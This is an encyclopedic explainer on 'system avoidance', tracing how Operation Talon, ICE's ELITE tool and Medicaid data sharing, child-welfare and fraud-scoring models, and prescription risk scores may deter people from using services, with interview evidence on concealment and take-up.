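# Avoiding healthcare, benefits, schools and courts when their records feed enforcement models

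## Why people stay away from services that keep records

Some people stay away from clinics, benefit offices, schools and courts because those places keep records that may help an authority find, investigate or punish them or a relative. Sociologists call this system avoidance. It comes up in research on policing, immigration enforcement and welfare fraud, and lately in arguments about software that searches or scores service records to pick out people for enforcement. It is hard to establish how many people stay away for this reason rather than some other, and what exactly they are reacting to.

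Operation Talon, a US arrest programme that began in 1997, shows where such a fear can come from. In 1996, Congress passed a welfare reform law that barred people with outstanding felony warrants, and people who had broken the terms of parole or probation, from food stamps (federal help with buying food) and some other benefits. Police had previously needed legal process to see welfare records, as Gustafson explains in *The Criminalization of Poverty* (2009), but the new law let an officer get a recipient's address, Social Security number and photograph just by asking.

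The inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA OIG), the department that oversees food stamps, used this access to run Talon. Investigators matched police lists of wanted people against food stamp rolls. Typically, a wanted person then got a call about a problem with their benefits or a bonus to collect, and went to the welfare office, where a sheriff's officer was waiting. USDA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2006) reports a total of 10,980 arrests by 30 September 2006.

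USDA OIG's *Operation Talon* (2000) describes the arrest of a murder suspect at a homeless shelter, whose address the suspect had given on a food stamp application. The government web page *Big Results from Small Starts* describes, in a somewhat gleeful tone, an operation in Washington, DC, in which officers invented a firm called Casino Tours International. They offered wanted people a free day's gambling in Atlantic City, with a $50 stake and a gym bag, and took those who accepted to jail by bus.

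Only 678 of the 6,733 arrests up to September 2000, about one in ten, were for violent crimes (homicide, forcible sex offences, kidnapping, assault or robbery). GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 7,981 Talon arrests up to March 2002 in *Welfare Reform* (2002), of which 5,165 were for felonies or for parole and probation violations. The other 35% were based on misdemeanour warrants, which the 1996 bar on benefits did not cover. So people with outstanding warrants for minor offences had reason to think Talon applied to them. Whether they acted on that belief is unclear. Gustafson noted in 2009 that researchers had not yet explored the programme's effects on families receiving benefits.

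### The terms

*Surveillance and System Avoidance* (Brayne, 2014) introduced the term "system avoidance" for the practice of avoiding institutions that keep formal records and so raise the risk that the authorities will watch or catch a person. Talon is one of the examples behind the term. Brayne calls an institution "surveilling" if it must keep records on the people it deals with, as hospitals, banks, schools and employers do. The label applies whatever the motive for keeping records; a hospital, for example, needs to identify its patients in order to bill their insurers. Brayne compares these institutions with churches and volunteer groups, which may also keep records but usually let people take part without showing identification.

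Take-up is the share of people eligible for a service who use it. For food stamps it was 67% in 2006, according to figures Gustafson cites, so a third of eligible people were missing even before fear is considered as a reason. A chilling effect is a fall in some lawful activity, here the use of services, caused by fear of what may follow. It appears in the totals, while system avoidance is the behavior of an individual. Spillover is avoidance by people who are not themselves targets, such as citizens with non-citizen relatives.

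An enforcement model is software that scores, ranks or locates people so that an authority can investigate, detain or penalise them. One example is ELITE, a tool for US immigration officers described in the next section.

### Weighing a visit

A simple rule captures the choice. Let *b* be what a person gains by using the service. Let *p* be how much they think using it raises the chance that an authority will find them, and *L* what they would lose if that happened. They use the service if

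*b* > *p* × *L*.

A hypothetical mother values a year of food stamps at $2,000 and puts the cost of her own detention, in lost wages, legal fees and childcare, at $40,000. Applying is worthwhile for her if it raises her chance of detention by less than 5 percentage points (2,000 / 40,000). If the true increase is 1 point, her expected loss is $400 and she would come out $1,600 ahead. But a neighbour has told her about an arrest at the benefits office, and she believes the increase is 10 points. She therefore expects to lose $4,000 and does not apply.

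If the agency halves the true risk without her hearing of it, she still stays at home. If instead the rumour fades and her estimate drops to 3 points while the true risk stays at 1, she applies, because $1,200 is less than $2,000. Her choice depends only on what she believes the risk to be, but the true risk determines whether that choice was good for her. A person who thinks the risk is 1 point when it is 10 will walk in and regret it, and telephone stings depend on people making this mistake.

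Some evidence suggests that people can fear more record sharing than actually takes place. Brayne cites a 2008 study by Rourke O'Brien of people on cash welfare who avoided banks because they worried that caseworkers could monitor their transactions and find a reason to cut them off. Some worried about this even in states where the welfare application did not ask for recent bank records.

People in the Talon years also could not have worked out the true value of *p* with much confidence. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays cash to poor people who are old, blind or disabled, and between 1997 and 2001 the agency that runs it identified 45,071 recipients as fugitives. It reported 5,019 of them apprehended, about 11%, according to GAO. In Salt Lake City, Talon investigators matched 50 food stamp recipients to warrants, and USDA OIG's *38 Fugitive Felons Arrested in Salt Lake City in Operation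 Talon* (2002) reports 38 arrests, or 76%. Neither ratio measures *p*, because both count only people whom the computer had already matched. The FBI's warrant database held only about 30% of state and local warrants, so many wanted people would never have been matched. Some of those arrested would also have encountered the police eventually, even if they had not received benefits. For somebody with no warrant, *p* was presumably close to zero, apart from cases of mistaken identity.

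Because *p* is a *rise* in risk, it differs between people who are already on file and people who are not. Talon searched for current and former recipients, so a family that dropped its food stamps still had its old address in the records and became safer only as that address went out of date. A family that had never applied could keep its address out of the files altogether. If people reason this way, avoidance should show more in new applications than in renewals, and more in check-ups than in emergencies, where *b* is very large. People may not reason this way, and the rule does not explain how dread or rumour sets *p*.

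The same rule covers spillover if *L* includes harm to somebody else. A child may be entitled to food stamps while the parent who has to apply faces all the risk, so the child loses *b* because of the parent's *L*. The 1996 rules gave households some reason to worry about this. Gustafson notes that an officer could request a recipient's details just because someone in the household had information the officer needed for official duties.

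### Officers, shared records and models

A person's estimate of *p* can rise because officers make arrests at or near the service, because the service passes its records to the police, or because software scores those records and picks out names. Studies often group these causes together as "enforcement". The difference matters to anyone who designs or evaluates a model, because removing the model won't reduce avoidance caused by a patrol car outside the clinic.

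Talon combined shared records with arrests that people could see or hear about. Its matching comes close to the definition of an enforcement model because it located people, but it is better described as record sharing. It estimated nothing and only returned the address already on file for a person named on a warrant.

Agencies can also share records without making arrests in view of people seeking services. The SSI programme compared its rolls with warrant files every month, with no officer in any waiting room, and it observed a 60-day period meant to keep recipients from learning that the police had their whereabouts. The casino bus trip drew on benefit records but kept the arrests away from the benefit office. *Big Results from Small Starts* lists safe access to welfare offices for legitimate applicants as one aim of such stings, so someone in government had evidently recognised the problem.

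To isolate the effect of visible enforcement, a researcher needs the dates and places of arrests, and attendance figures from offices near and far from them that follow the same data rules. If attendance drops at the office where deputies made arrests but not at one across town, the arrests are a more likely cause than the data rules. Some people across town will also have heard about the arrests, so the difference in attendance understates the effect.

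Studying the effect of record sharing requires a different comparison, between places where a sharing rule has become public but has not yet led to arrests and places without such a rule. If applications fell in the first group while arrests stayed flat, it would be hard to attribute the fall to officers. Pires de Vasconcelos argues in *Surveillance, System Avoidance, and the Health of People Formerly Incarcerated* that recent attempts to merge separate government data systems can push people with criminal records away from health care. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from earlier studies of people who had been through the criminal justice system, not from measurements taken after a merger.

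The effect of the model itself is the hardest to isolate. A researcher would need an authority that already held the records and made arrests, then introduced the scoring in some districts before others while the number and location of arrests stayed about the same. Even then, the evidence needed depends on whether residents knew about the model. If they had not heard of it, it could change *p* only by leading to more arrests or arrests of different people, and residents would be reacting to those arrests. Tracing that effect requires logs of which arrests began with a lead from the model. If residents had heard of the model, it could keep them away before it had been used to find anyone, and the best evidence would be a survey asking how likely they think they are to be found, and why.

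Thirty-four state food stamp programmes told GAO that police had sought information since the 1996 law, but only five states kept data on the requests.

### Three things that look like avoidance

People may be absent from an institution because it turned them away, not because they fear it. Employers check criminal records, so a man who is out of work after a conviction may be avoiding jobs that keep records or may be failing to get hired, and Brayne treats employment as the outcome where the two are hardest to separate. They are easier to separate in medical care, because doctors cannot refuse a patient over contact with the police. They are nearly as easy to separate for bank accounts, since Brayne writes that, among types of criminal justice contact, only fraud-related convictions can bar a person from opening one. She also says that existing survey data do not readily allow a direct test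 of avoidance as the mechanism.

People also lose benefits because of paperwork. California ended 24,970 cash welfare grants in December 2008, 10,898 of them because the recipient had failed to complete or return a form. Fingerprinting is both a chore and a form of surveillance. A 2004 study that Gustafson cites found applicants 23% less likely to finish applying for food stamps at offices that required fingerprints. Some may have feared the database, and others may have given up because of the extra trip. Outside one Northern California welfare office, Gustafson routinely met applicants who were on their second or third appointment because the machine had been broken. The study's comparison alone cannot show how much of the difference came from fear and how much from inconvenience.

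Other people leave because a rule says they must. By GAO's count, food stamps, SSI and cash welfare together dropped about 110,000 people as fugitives in the years after the 1996 law. If a man with a felony warrant stops claiming, the law has worked as Congress intended, and true take-up does not fall because he is no longer eligible. A researcher using a household survey will rarely know about the warrant, and so will usually count him as an eligible person who stayed away. His children remain eligible, however, and if the whole household stops claiming because of him, the children's loss of benefits counts as avoidance.

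Food stamp participation among eligible people fell during the Talon years, but the decline began in 1994, three years before Talon's first arrests. The federal review *Food Stamp Program* reports an official estimate that at least 60% of the overall decline involved people on cash welfare. It also raises the concern that programme rules were making participation hard for working families affected by welfare reform. Brayne found no link between criminal justice contact and food stamp receipt in a supplementary analysis. She takes this as a sign that public assistance may work differently from hospitals, banks and other surveilling institutions. She says her data cannot show whether worry about surveillance lowers benefit receipt among people with criminal justice contact, or whether the criminal justice and public assistance systems are so intertwined that such contact does not deter them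 from claiming.

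## Systems that use service records to choose targets

Operation Talon's computers compared two lists of names and returned addresses for the matches. Some later systems also assign scores, which measure things as different as the reliability of an address and a child's chance of entering foster care. Court filings, leaked documents and official reviews show a good deal about the data used and what officials do with the output, but whether people avoid services because of these systems is a separate question.

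### ELITE

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) is a tool that the data analytics firm Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Cox (2026), in *USA*, a report for the news site 404 Media, describes it from a user guide that the site obtained. An officer sees a map of potential deportation targets and selects a person to open a dossier with their name, photograph, date of birth, full address and Alien Number, the code the government gives each immigrant. The dossier also shows where the address came from and an "address confidence score" out of 100. Two examples in the guide are 98.95 and 77.25.

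The score depends on the source of the address and how recent it is, not on the person's conduct. Someone convicted of murder and someone who overstayed a visa by a week would get the same score if ICE's address records for them were of the same kind and age. Nothing in Cox's account indicates that a score of 77.25 means a 77% chance of finding the person at home. ICE pays private investigators and bounty hunters to help verify addresses, so it presumably doesn't rely on the scores alone.

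The guide lists the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CLEAR (probably a commercial data product from Thomson Reuters) and the agency that handles citizenship applications among the sources for addresses. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) describes the HHS data as Medicaid data. Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes, and an HHS agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), runs the federal side of it.

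Cox's account names only HHS, which runs programmes besides Medicaid. But CHLPI's *Medicaid Data Sharing with ICE* (2026), a briefing from a health law centre at Harvard, reports that ICE has acknowledged receiving Medicaid data from CMS after a request in June 2025 and uploading it to its own systems. Medicaid addresses therefore very likely reach ELITE. No published document appears to trace a particular record from a hospital to an arrest.

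Using a service can make a person easier to find, because recent addresses score higher. Suppose ICE's newest address for a woman comes from a 2019 visa form, and she has moved twice since. She gives birth in a hospital, which bills Medicaid for emergency care and gives it her current address. If that record reaches ELITE, her dossier will have a newer address and probably a higher score. Her neighbour has a green card application pending, so ICE already knows where he lives, and a similar hospital visit would add almost nothing to his risk. Under the rule in the previous section, a health record raises *p* only when it improves on the information the authority already has.

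The increase may also come late. *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, notes that the national Medicaid file available to researchers is generally almost two years old. CMS probably has newer data, but KFF could not establish how much newer.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, gives the public a much narrower description. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the entry for ELITE in DHS's 2025 inventory of AI systems, says the system began operating on 7 June 2025. It describes language models that extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, which officers would otherwise have to find by hand. The entry does not mention a map, a confidence score or health records.

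DHS first presumed that ELITE was "high-impact", a category that requires extra testing and oversight under federal policy, but later decided that it was not. It reasoned that officers review the addresses before acting, so the output is not "a principal basis" for decisions with serious effects on anyone. This reasoning is fair for software that reads warrants, but less convincing for the tool that officers have described in court.

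Those descriptions come from a lawsuit over warrantless arrests in Oregon. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that one officer called ELITE "kind of like Google Maps", with a marker for each person who had an "immigration nexus". That term could cover anyone who had ever dealt with the immigration authorities, including people who had since become citizens. Testimony also described the leads as generally "not accurate". The court record indicates that officers used the map to find areas where many such people lived.

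Agents went to an apartment complex in Woodburn based on intelligence from their Portland office and ran number plates through a database. They followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A family that stopped going to the clinic after an operation like this would be reacting to visible enforcement.

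In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai barred warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer has probable cause to believe that the particular person would escape before the officer could get a warrant. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order does not stop the use of ELITE.

### The Medicaid dispute

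In 2013, shortly before coverage under the Affordable Care Act began, ICE issued a memo promising not to use information from health coverage applications for immigration enforcement. CMS told applicants much the same on its website. People enrolled under that promise for the next 12 years.

CMS began passing Medicaid data to ICE in June 2025. News reports that month said the data covered millions of noncitizens in California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, DC. According to KFF, a formal agreement in July would give selected ICE employees direct access to the national Medicaid file for renewable two-month periods, allowing them to retrieve names, addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, ethnicity and race. The agreement's text also mentions bank account details and internet addresses as information that could help locate people. The agreement did not limit access to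 noncitizens' records, and Bove puts the number of patients covered at nearly 80 million. The text became public only in January 2026, through litigation.

California and 19 other states sued on 1 July 2025. On 12 August, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the sharing of those states' data. He found nothing categorically unlawful about DHS obtaining data from a health agency, but he found that the agencies had dropped a long-standing policy without a reasoned process. The agencies then gave their reasons. ICE formally withdrew the 2013 promise in October, and CMS published a notice on 25 November that it would share the data.

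*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), which Chhabria issued on 29 December, let part of the new policy go ahead. CMS could give ICE the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people who were not lawfully in the country. It could not share health records, or anything about citizens and lawful permanent residents (green card holders). CMS could not share even the permitted data if it could not separate them from the rest. The order covered 22 states, since Kentucky and Wisconsin had joined the case, and its limits did not apply elsewhere.

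Separating undocumented people's Medicaid records from those of immigrants with legal status is difficult. The version of the Medicaid file that researchers use has no field for undocumented people, as KFF pointed out on 14 January 2026. It groups them with others for whom Medicaid will pay only emergency bills, including green card holders in their first five years and other immigrants with legal status. Some people will also have gained legal status since a hospital or state agency recorded their details.

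By then, CMS had sent ICE too much data. On 7 January it sent a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another transfer that month, of data on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. The states asked the court on 26 March to enforce its order, and on 9 April the government admitted that it had improperly shared the Minnesota data. At a hearing on 30 April, it agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for the time being (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). Chhabria paused data sharing for immigration enforcement in late May.

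In July, the Justice Department told the court that CMS had accidentally sent the 7 January file to ICE a second time, while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE official Alberto Briseno declared that staff had deleted this second copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the file from January. Briseno then told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that ICE had found every version.

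ICE had also passed the January file to Palantir. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reports that the states disclosed this in a motion on 16 July. When the states asked what the government had done to make sure its contractors had purged the data, they were told that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there. Palantir told NPR that the file "was purged pursuant to government instruction" and that its customers control their own data. NPR does not report that anyone loaded the file into ELITE.

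The government asked Chhabria to widen the group whose data ICE could use to potentially all immigrants without permanent status. Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports that he ruled on 3 September that ICE could not have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas. He was sceptical about including people with Temporary Protected Status, which shields nationals of certain countries in crisis, or people who came as children and are protected under the DACA programme. "I don't understand the magic of permanently in that context," he said. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he ordered the two sides to agree on the scope of the injunction. No later ruling on its scope appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

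The states succeeded, but in a separate case a New York federal judge declined to block an HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies. The nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

### The government's case for sharing

The legal argument for sharing the data with DHS is strong, at least for addresses. One federal statute provides that information in any agency's records about the identity and location of noncitizens "shall be made available" to the immigration authorities on request. Another gives the head of DHS access to information that other agencies hold. The states argued that DHS's right to request data does not permit CMS to share it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument because DHS's entitlement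 would mean little if other agencies could refuse. It also found that the health privacy rules have an exception for law enforcement, and that the Privacy Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents.

ICE adds that noncitizens must typically give DHS this kind of information anyway. On that view, Medicaid only supplies what the person already owed.

The agencies argue that officers need current addresses and phone numbers to enforce immigration law effectively. ICE considered the interests of people who had relied on the old promise but gave those interests "little to no weight". It also gave little weight to the states' interests because, it said, they simply reflected the scheme Congress had created. Chhabria called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted their reasoning on basic data, because courts must be highly deferential when they review such decisions.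 He did not have to decide whether better addresses were worth the care that people might forgo, and his order mentions no estimate from either agency of how many would leave Medicaid.

Many of those people would not be targets. CHLPI counts 5.9 million citizen children with Medicaid or related coverage who live with at least one noncitizen. KFF expects data sharing to make such families more reluctant to enrol. Immigrant enrolment in California has already fallen, although raids and other policy changes happened in the same period. The states argue that each new breach makes it harder to reassure patients. Hospitals must decide whether to warn people about a risk that nobody can describe precisely.

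### Child welfare and school records

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has scored families reported to its child maltreatment hotline since August 2016. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses the county's records on the household to produce a score from 1 to 20. The first version used records of earlier child welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and drug treatment, and public benefits. A higher score means a higher estimated chance that the child will be in foster care within two years. The tool therefore predicts a decision by officials and judges and does not directly predict harm to the child.

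Call screeners see the score when they decide whether to send an investigator. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides them. The county says in its defence that staff make the decision, using the score as one input, and that the tool plays no part in removing a child from home.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has published the method behind its child welfare screening tool and an ethics review, which is more than most operators do. But the Associated Press reported in 2022 that families and their lawyers could not find out the families' scores. Virginia Eubanks objected in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that a family using public drug treatment leaves a record the tool can use, while a family paying a private clinic may leave none. That gives a worried parent a reason to avoid public treatment, and some parents have described similar fears of child welfare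 agencies in interviews. The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool, which the county was still using, discriminated against people with disabilities.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, combined school grades, attendance and discipline records with child welfare histories and its own files. It used these records to list children who might, in the words of its manual, "fall into a life of crime". A child who had done nothing illegal could be listed, partly because of poor marks or violence at home. The *Tampa Bay Times* revealed the list in November 2020, when it had 420 names. The children and their parents had not known about the list. The sheriff's office replied that it used the list to help officers in schools offer mentoring and support.

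The school district narrowed the sheriff's access to its data in 2021. Residents sued over a related programme in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people the sheriff's office had ranked as likely reoffenders. The office ended the programme, then settled the lawsuit in December 2024 and admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights. The case concerned the home visits, so it did not decide whether police may use school records to make a list of children.

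### Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) let public bodies pool data on residents to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Regulations from 2014 allowed 17 categories of data, including benefits, tax, housing, education, debts and health insurance. SyRI produced a "risk report" on people whom its model flagged as worth investigating. Agencies ran it on particular neighbourhoods, generally poor ones, and did not notify each resident whose data they had searched.

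The Dutch government argued that a risk report had no legal consequences until an official had looked into it, and that publishing the risk model would help people evade it. The District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had disclosed so little about the model that the court could not check how it worked. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

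The childcare benefits scandal involved a different system, a model the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong or fraudulent. To make the best use of limited staff, the tax authority had them check the highest-scoring applications. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.

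The tax authority stopped payments to thousands of families and demanded that some repay tens of thousands of euros, often over small mistakes. The model caused only part of the harm. Much of it came from very strict repayment rules and investigators' own suspicions. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the authority has abandoned the model. The records came from the benefit claim itself, so parents could avoid being scored only by not claiming.

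### Prescription risk scores

NarxCare, from the US company Bamboo Health, uses state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids and sedatives, to score patients. The scores are based on factors like doses, overlapping prescriptions, and the number of prescribers and pharmacies. Each patient gets a score for each type of drug and another for overdose risk, all on scales that go up to 999. Doctors and pharmacists see these scores when deciding whether to prescribe or dispense.

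Many states' prescription databases have NarxCare built in. The company behind it says the scores support clinical judgement and should not be the sole reason for refusing treatment. The full scoring method is proprietary, and many patients learn that they have a score only when a doctor mentions it. In 2021, Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired* on a woman with severe pain whose doctors had cut her off. The woman later suspected that drugs prescribed for her dogs had counted against her.

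NarxCare is a borderline enforcement model because its score goes to a clinician, but police and licensing boards can obtain the underlying prescription records under rules that vary by state. A patient who stops seeing doctors may fear the police or may expect another refusal.

### What the operators measured

None of these operators appears to have published a measurement of how service use changed after its system began. Allegheny County came closest to being able to do so. It commissioned an evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford, whose 2019 report covered whether screeners were identifying the children who needed help, racial disparities and workload. Their data began with calls to the hotline, so it would not have shown that a mother had given up drug treatment to keep it off her record. DHS's inventory entry for ELITE lists less time spent on data and better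 leads for officers as expected benefits, but does not mention patients who leave Medicaid.

CMS could try to measure this now, because it holds the enrolment files and its sharing rules have differed since December 2025 between the 22 states in the lawsuit and the rest. Comparing new applications in the two groups would test the effect of record sharing, though not of ELITE itself. However, families in a lawsuit state such as California may not trust an injunction that CMS has already broken, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

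## What people say in interviews

Sociologists have spent years interviewing wanted men, poor mothers and undocumented parents about how they deal with hospitals, schools and benefit offices. These interviews are the best source on what people fear, and they can explain why a family left Medicaid, which enrolment files can't. They also reveal behaviour that attendance figures miss, such as a patient who keeps every appointment but stops telling her doctor the truth.

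Interviews are much worse at showing how many people do this. Researchers often find participants through clinics, community groups and friends of friends, so if 20 of 40 mothers describe hiding something, the share among all poor mothers could be far from half. Interviewers also can't see what a person would have done without the fear. The sociologist Alice Goffman wrote in 2009 that young men wanted by the police also blamed their legal trouble for failures that would have happened anyway. A father who says he missed a birth because of a warrant may be right, or he may have had several reasons and given the most respectable one.

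### Staying away from hospitals

Goffman spent six years among a group of friends in a mixed-income Black neighbourhood of Philadelphia, where many young men had warrants out for minor matters. Her book *On the Run* (2014) describes one of the friends, whom she calls Alex, going to hospital for the birth of his child. Police arrested him there for a parole violation, and also arrested two other men on the maternity floor. By her account, the officers told her they usually checked the names of visitors and patients for warrants when they came to a hospital on other business. Other men in the group then hesitated to go to hospital when their children were born. Goffman also wrote that police waited outside hospitals in poor Black areas and checked the IDs of men going in, to meet informal arrest quotas.

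Steven Lubet, a law professor at Northwestern University, doubted this. He cited a police spokesperson who said officers were not allowed to examine visitor logs, and he argued that federal health privacy rules would prevent it. Goffman answered in *A Reply to Professor Lubet's Critique* that those rules protect patients, not visitors, and that the city's children's hospital ran some visitors' names through criminal databases. Philadelphia magazine's *Alice Goffman's Book on "Fugitive Life" in Philly Under Attack* reported that the hospital knew of no police request for its visitor data, that only sworn officers can log in to the database of open warrants, and that the hospital's guards are not police.

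A *New York Times* writer later reported finding corroboration. Lubet replied in The Faculty Lounge's *Source Checking the New York Times Magazine* (2016) that the three newspaper stories, from Dallas, New Orleans and Brockton, Massachusetts, described quite different incidents. Nobody could check the claim at its source because Goffman had shredded her field notes and did not name the hospitals, a complaint that Lawyers, Guns & Money's *on the run* (2015) relays. The anthropology blog Savage Minds (2015) called her "more or less vindicated" on other points but listed the hospital records as unresolved.

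Lawyers, Guns & Money's *go ask alice* (2016) raises the possibility that Alex's arrest happened but the officers misled Alice Goffman about how common it was for police to check hospital records. Reason's *Is On the Run Flawed Sociology or Interesting Impressionistic Journalism?* suggests that officers may have done this unofficially, without a written policy. The arrest is plausible, but the claim that police routinely check hospital records remains unproven.

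Alex's friends couldn't settle this either, and the arrest of someone they knew alone may have raised their estimate of *p*. They feared that police officers would be at the hospital with a list of names. Checking names against warrants is the same kind of matching that Operation Talon used, and it involves no score.

Some men may have been avoiding public places in general as much as hospitals. *Men of color avoid public places out of fear* (2021) describes interviews by the criminologist Jamie Fader and her team with 45 men aged 25 to 34 in Frankford, a poor part of Philadelphia. Nearly all the men of colour said they stayed at home and out of public spaces to avoid encounters that might draw police attention. Fader's team also saw few men under 40 at community meetings, barber shops, boxing gyms and bars. These places keep few records of visitors, so the men were probably more worried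 about street violence and chance encounters with the police than about being recorded. Fader warns that the men may have made themselves sound more self-sufficient than they were.

### Going in but saying less

Child protective services (CPS) agencies investigate reports of child abuse and neglect, and can separate children from their parents. The law requires doctors, teachers and social workers to report suspected abuse or neglect, so any of them may prompt CPS to investigate a mother.

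For *Concealment and Constraint*, Fong (2019) interviewed 83 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island. The mothers knew that a doctor or teacher could report them, but this rarely led them to avoid a service altogether. They used services but kept quiet about hardship, their home life and their parenting. Fong calls this "selective visibility", a term that Bach and Terplan (2023), in *Stopping Criminalization at the Bedside*, apply to a pregnant woman in Tennessee who feared prosecution.

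A mother can apply the rule *b* > *p* × *L* to each thing she might say, as well as to the visit itself. A vaccination benefits her child a lot and gives the clinic little to report. Telling the nurse that there is no food at home might get her a food parcel or lead to an investigation. So she may well take her child to be vaccinated but not mention the lack of food.

Take-up figures would not show that people are using a service but withholding information from it. Suppose a clinic sees 200 new mothers, 30 of whom are depressed, and relies on what they tell the midwife. If 10 of the 30 say they feel fine, the clinic still counts 200 visits but can offer treatment to only 20 of the women who need it.

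For *Getting Eyes in the Home*, Fong observed CPS investigations in Connecticut and interviewed mothers, investigators and the professionals who had reported the families. The study covered 37 cases from two offices, according to The Society Pages. One mother learned that her prenatal clinic had reported her for testing positive for marijuana, and her first thought was that it had "snitched on me". After the birth, she suspected that she had postpartum depression but didn't tell the midwife, in case the midwife decided that she would hurt the baby.

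Fong traces these fears to the services that made the reports, not to surveillance technology. Mothers tended to be most hurt when the report came from someone they had worked with closely. One mother did worry about data, though. Her case had closed, and the investigator had helped find a summer camp for her child, but she said "I don't know how their databases work" and wondered whether a later accident would bring the paperwork out again. She was afraid of the file and did not mention a score. Her worry was reasonable, since the state keeps its records of investigations that find nothing and uses them in later risk assessments.

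Fong mostly chose families that had not been investigated before. The few mothers who had been tended to be less afraid, perhaps because they had kept their children, as happens in about 95% of cases nationally. Her sample may therefore overstate how afraid investigated mothers are in general.

Some parents not only conceal information but also go without help. *Saying 'I'm not okay' is extremely risky*, a study of queer parents after a birth, found that poor and young participants were especially likely to name fear of a CPS referral as a barrier to seeking help. *Understanding Barriers to Disclosure of and Treatment for Substance Use During Pregnancy* reports that some pregnant women who use drugs get no care at all. Researchers know less about programmes that parents can easily refuse, such as home visits to families with young children. *Social contexts and black families engagement in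 early childhood programs* (2025) notes that earlier studies had documented what mothers withhold from services, but had not examined whether the same fear reduces take-up of home visiting.

People can also be afraid without knowing the policy behind their fear. *Nurture together*, a study of migrant mothers in Britain, describes women who thought they could get into trouble with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, or lose their children if they gave a "wrong" answer at an antenatal appointment. In one workshop, two South Asian women were surprised to hear how worried four West African women were, so the stories had evidently spread in some circles but not others.

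### Records that people want

Many undocumented parents do things that create records about them, even though they have more to lose from a record than most people. Asad's *Engage and Evade* draws on interviews with 60 people in Dallas County, Texas, some repeated over several years, as well as hearings he watched at the Dallas immigration court and a national survey of how people spend their time. The undocumented parents tried to avoid the police and immigration officers, but they registered with the tax authority and enrolled their children in public health insurance. The government can use both to monitor them.

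The parents Asad interviewed dealt with institutions partly because few people with children can do without clinics and schools. Ettinger de Cuba (2025) likewise found that 30 immigrant mothers, interviewed in late 2020 and early 2021, put their children's healthcare first. The parents in Asad's study also hoped that a record of dealing properly with institutions would count in their favour, and they worried that evasion would give the government a reason to deport them. Cornejo Casares (2024), a review, presents this as a challenge to the usual picture of undocumented people hiding in the shadows.

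The hope that records will help someone stay has some basis in US law. Some undocumented people facing deportation can ask an immigration judge to let them stay. They must show, among other things, ten years' presence in the country and good moral character. Tax returns and records from schools and clinics can help prove this.

The rule needs another term to cover such cases. If *r* is what a person thinks the record itself is worth, they use the service when

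*b* + *r* > *p* × *L*.

The hypothetical mother in the first section valued food stamps at $2,000 and expected to lose $4,000 by applying. She would apply if she thought the record was worth more than the $2,000 difference.

The parents Asad interviewed feared the government's power to deport them, but he did his fieldwork before CMS began sending Medicaid data to ICE in 2025. ELITE takes an address from a health record and doesn't count years of paid taxes in a person's favor. Parents in Dallas may now put a lower value on *r*, a higher one on *p*, or both, but his interviews are too early to show whether they do.

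### Leaving Medicaid, and going back

Throughout 2025, immigrants called a Massachusetts help line because they wanted to cancel their Medicaid or were reluctant to enrol, according to a January 2026 *Boston Globe* article republished by Health Care For All, the group that runs the line. In NPR's *Medicaid can share data with ICE*, a manager at Venice Family Clinic in Los Angeles describes a patient who dropped her coverage because of the new policy, struggled without it, and came back because she needed her medication. An annual enrolment count could miss a gap in coverage like hers.

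Other patients stay enrolled despite their worries. A mother whom NPR calls P. has an 11-year-old daughter with Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder. Without Medicaid, the girl's care would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Everyone in the family has legal status, but immigration officers have detained friends of P.'s, and she fears that being enrolled in Medicaid could get her family detained too. She says she has kept the insurance because there is no other option.

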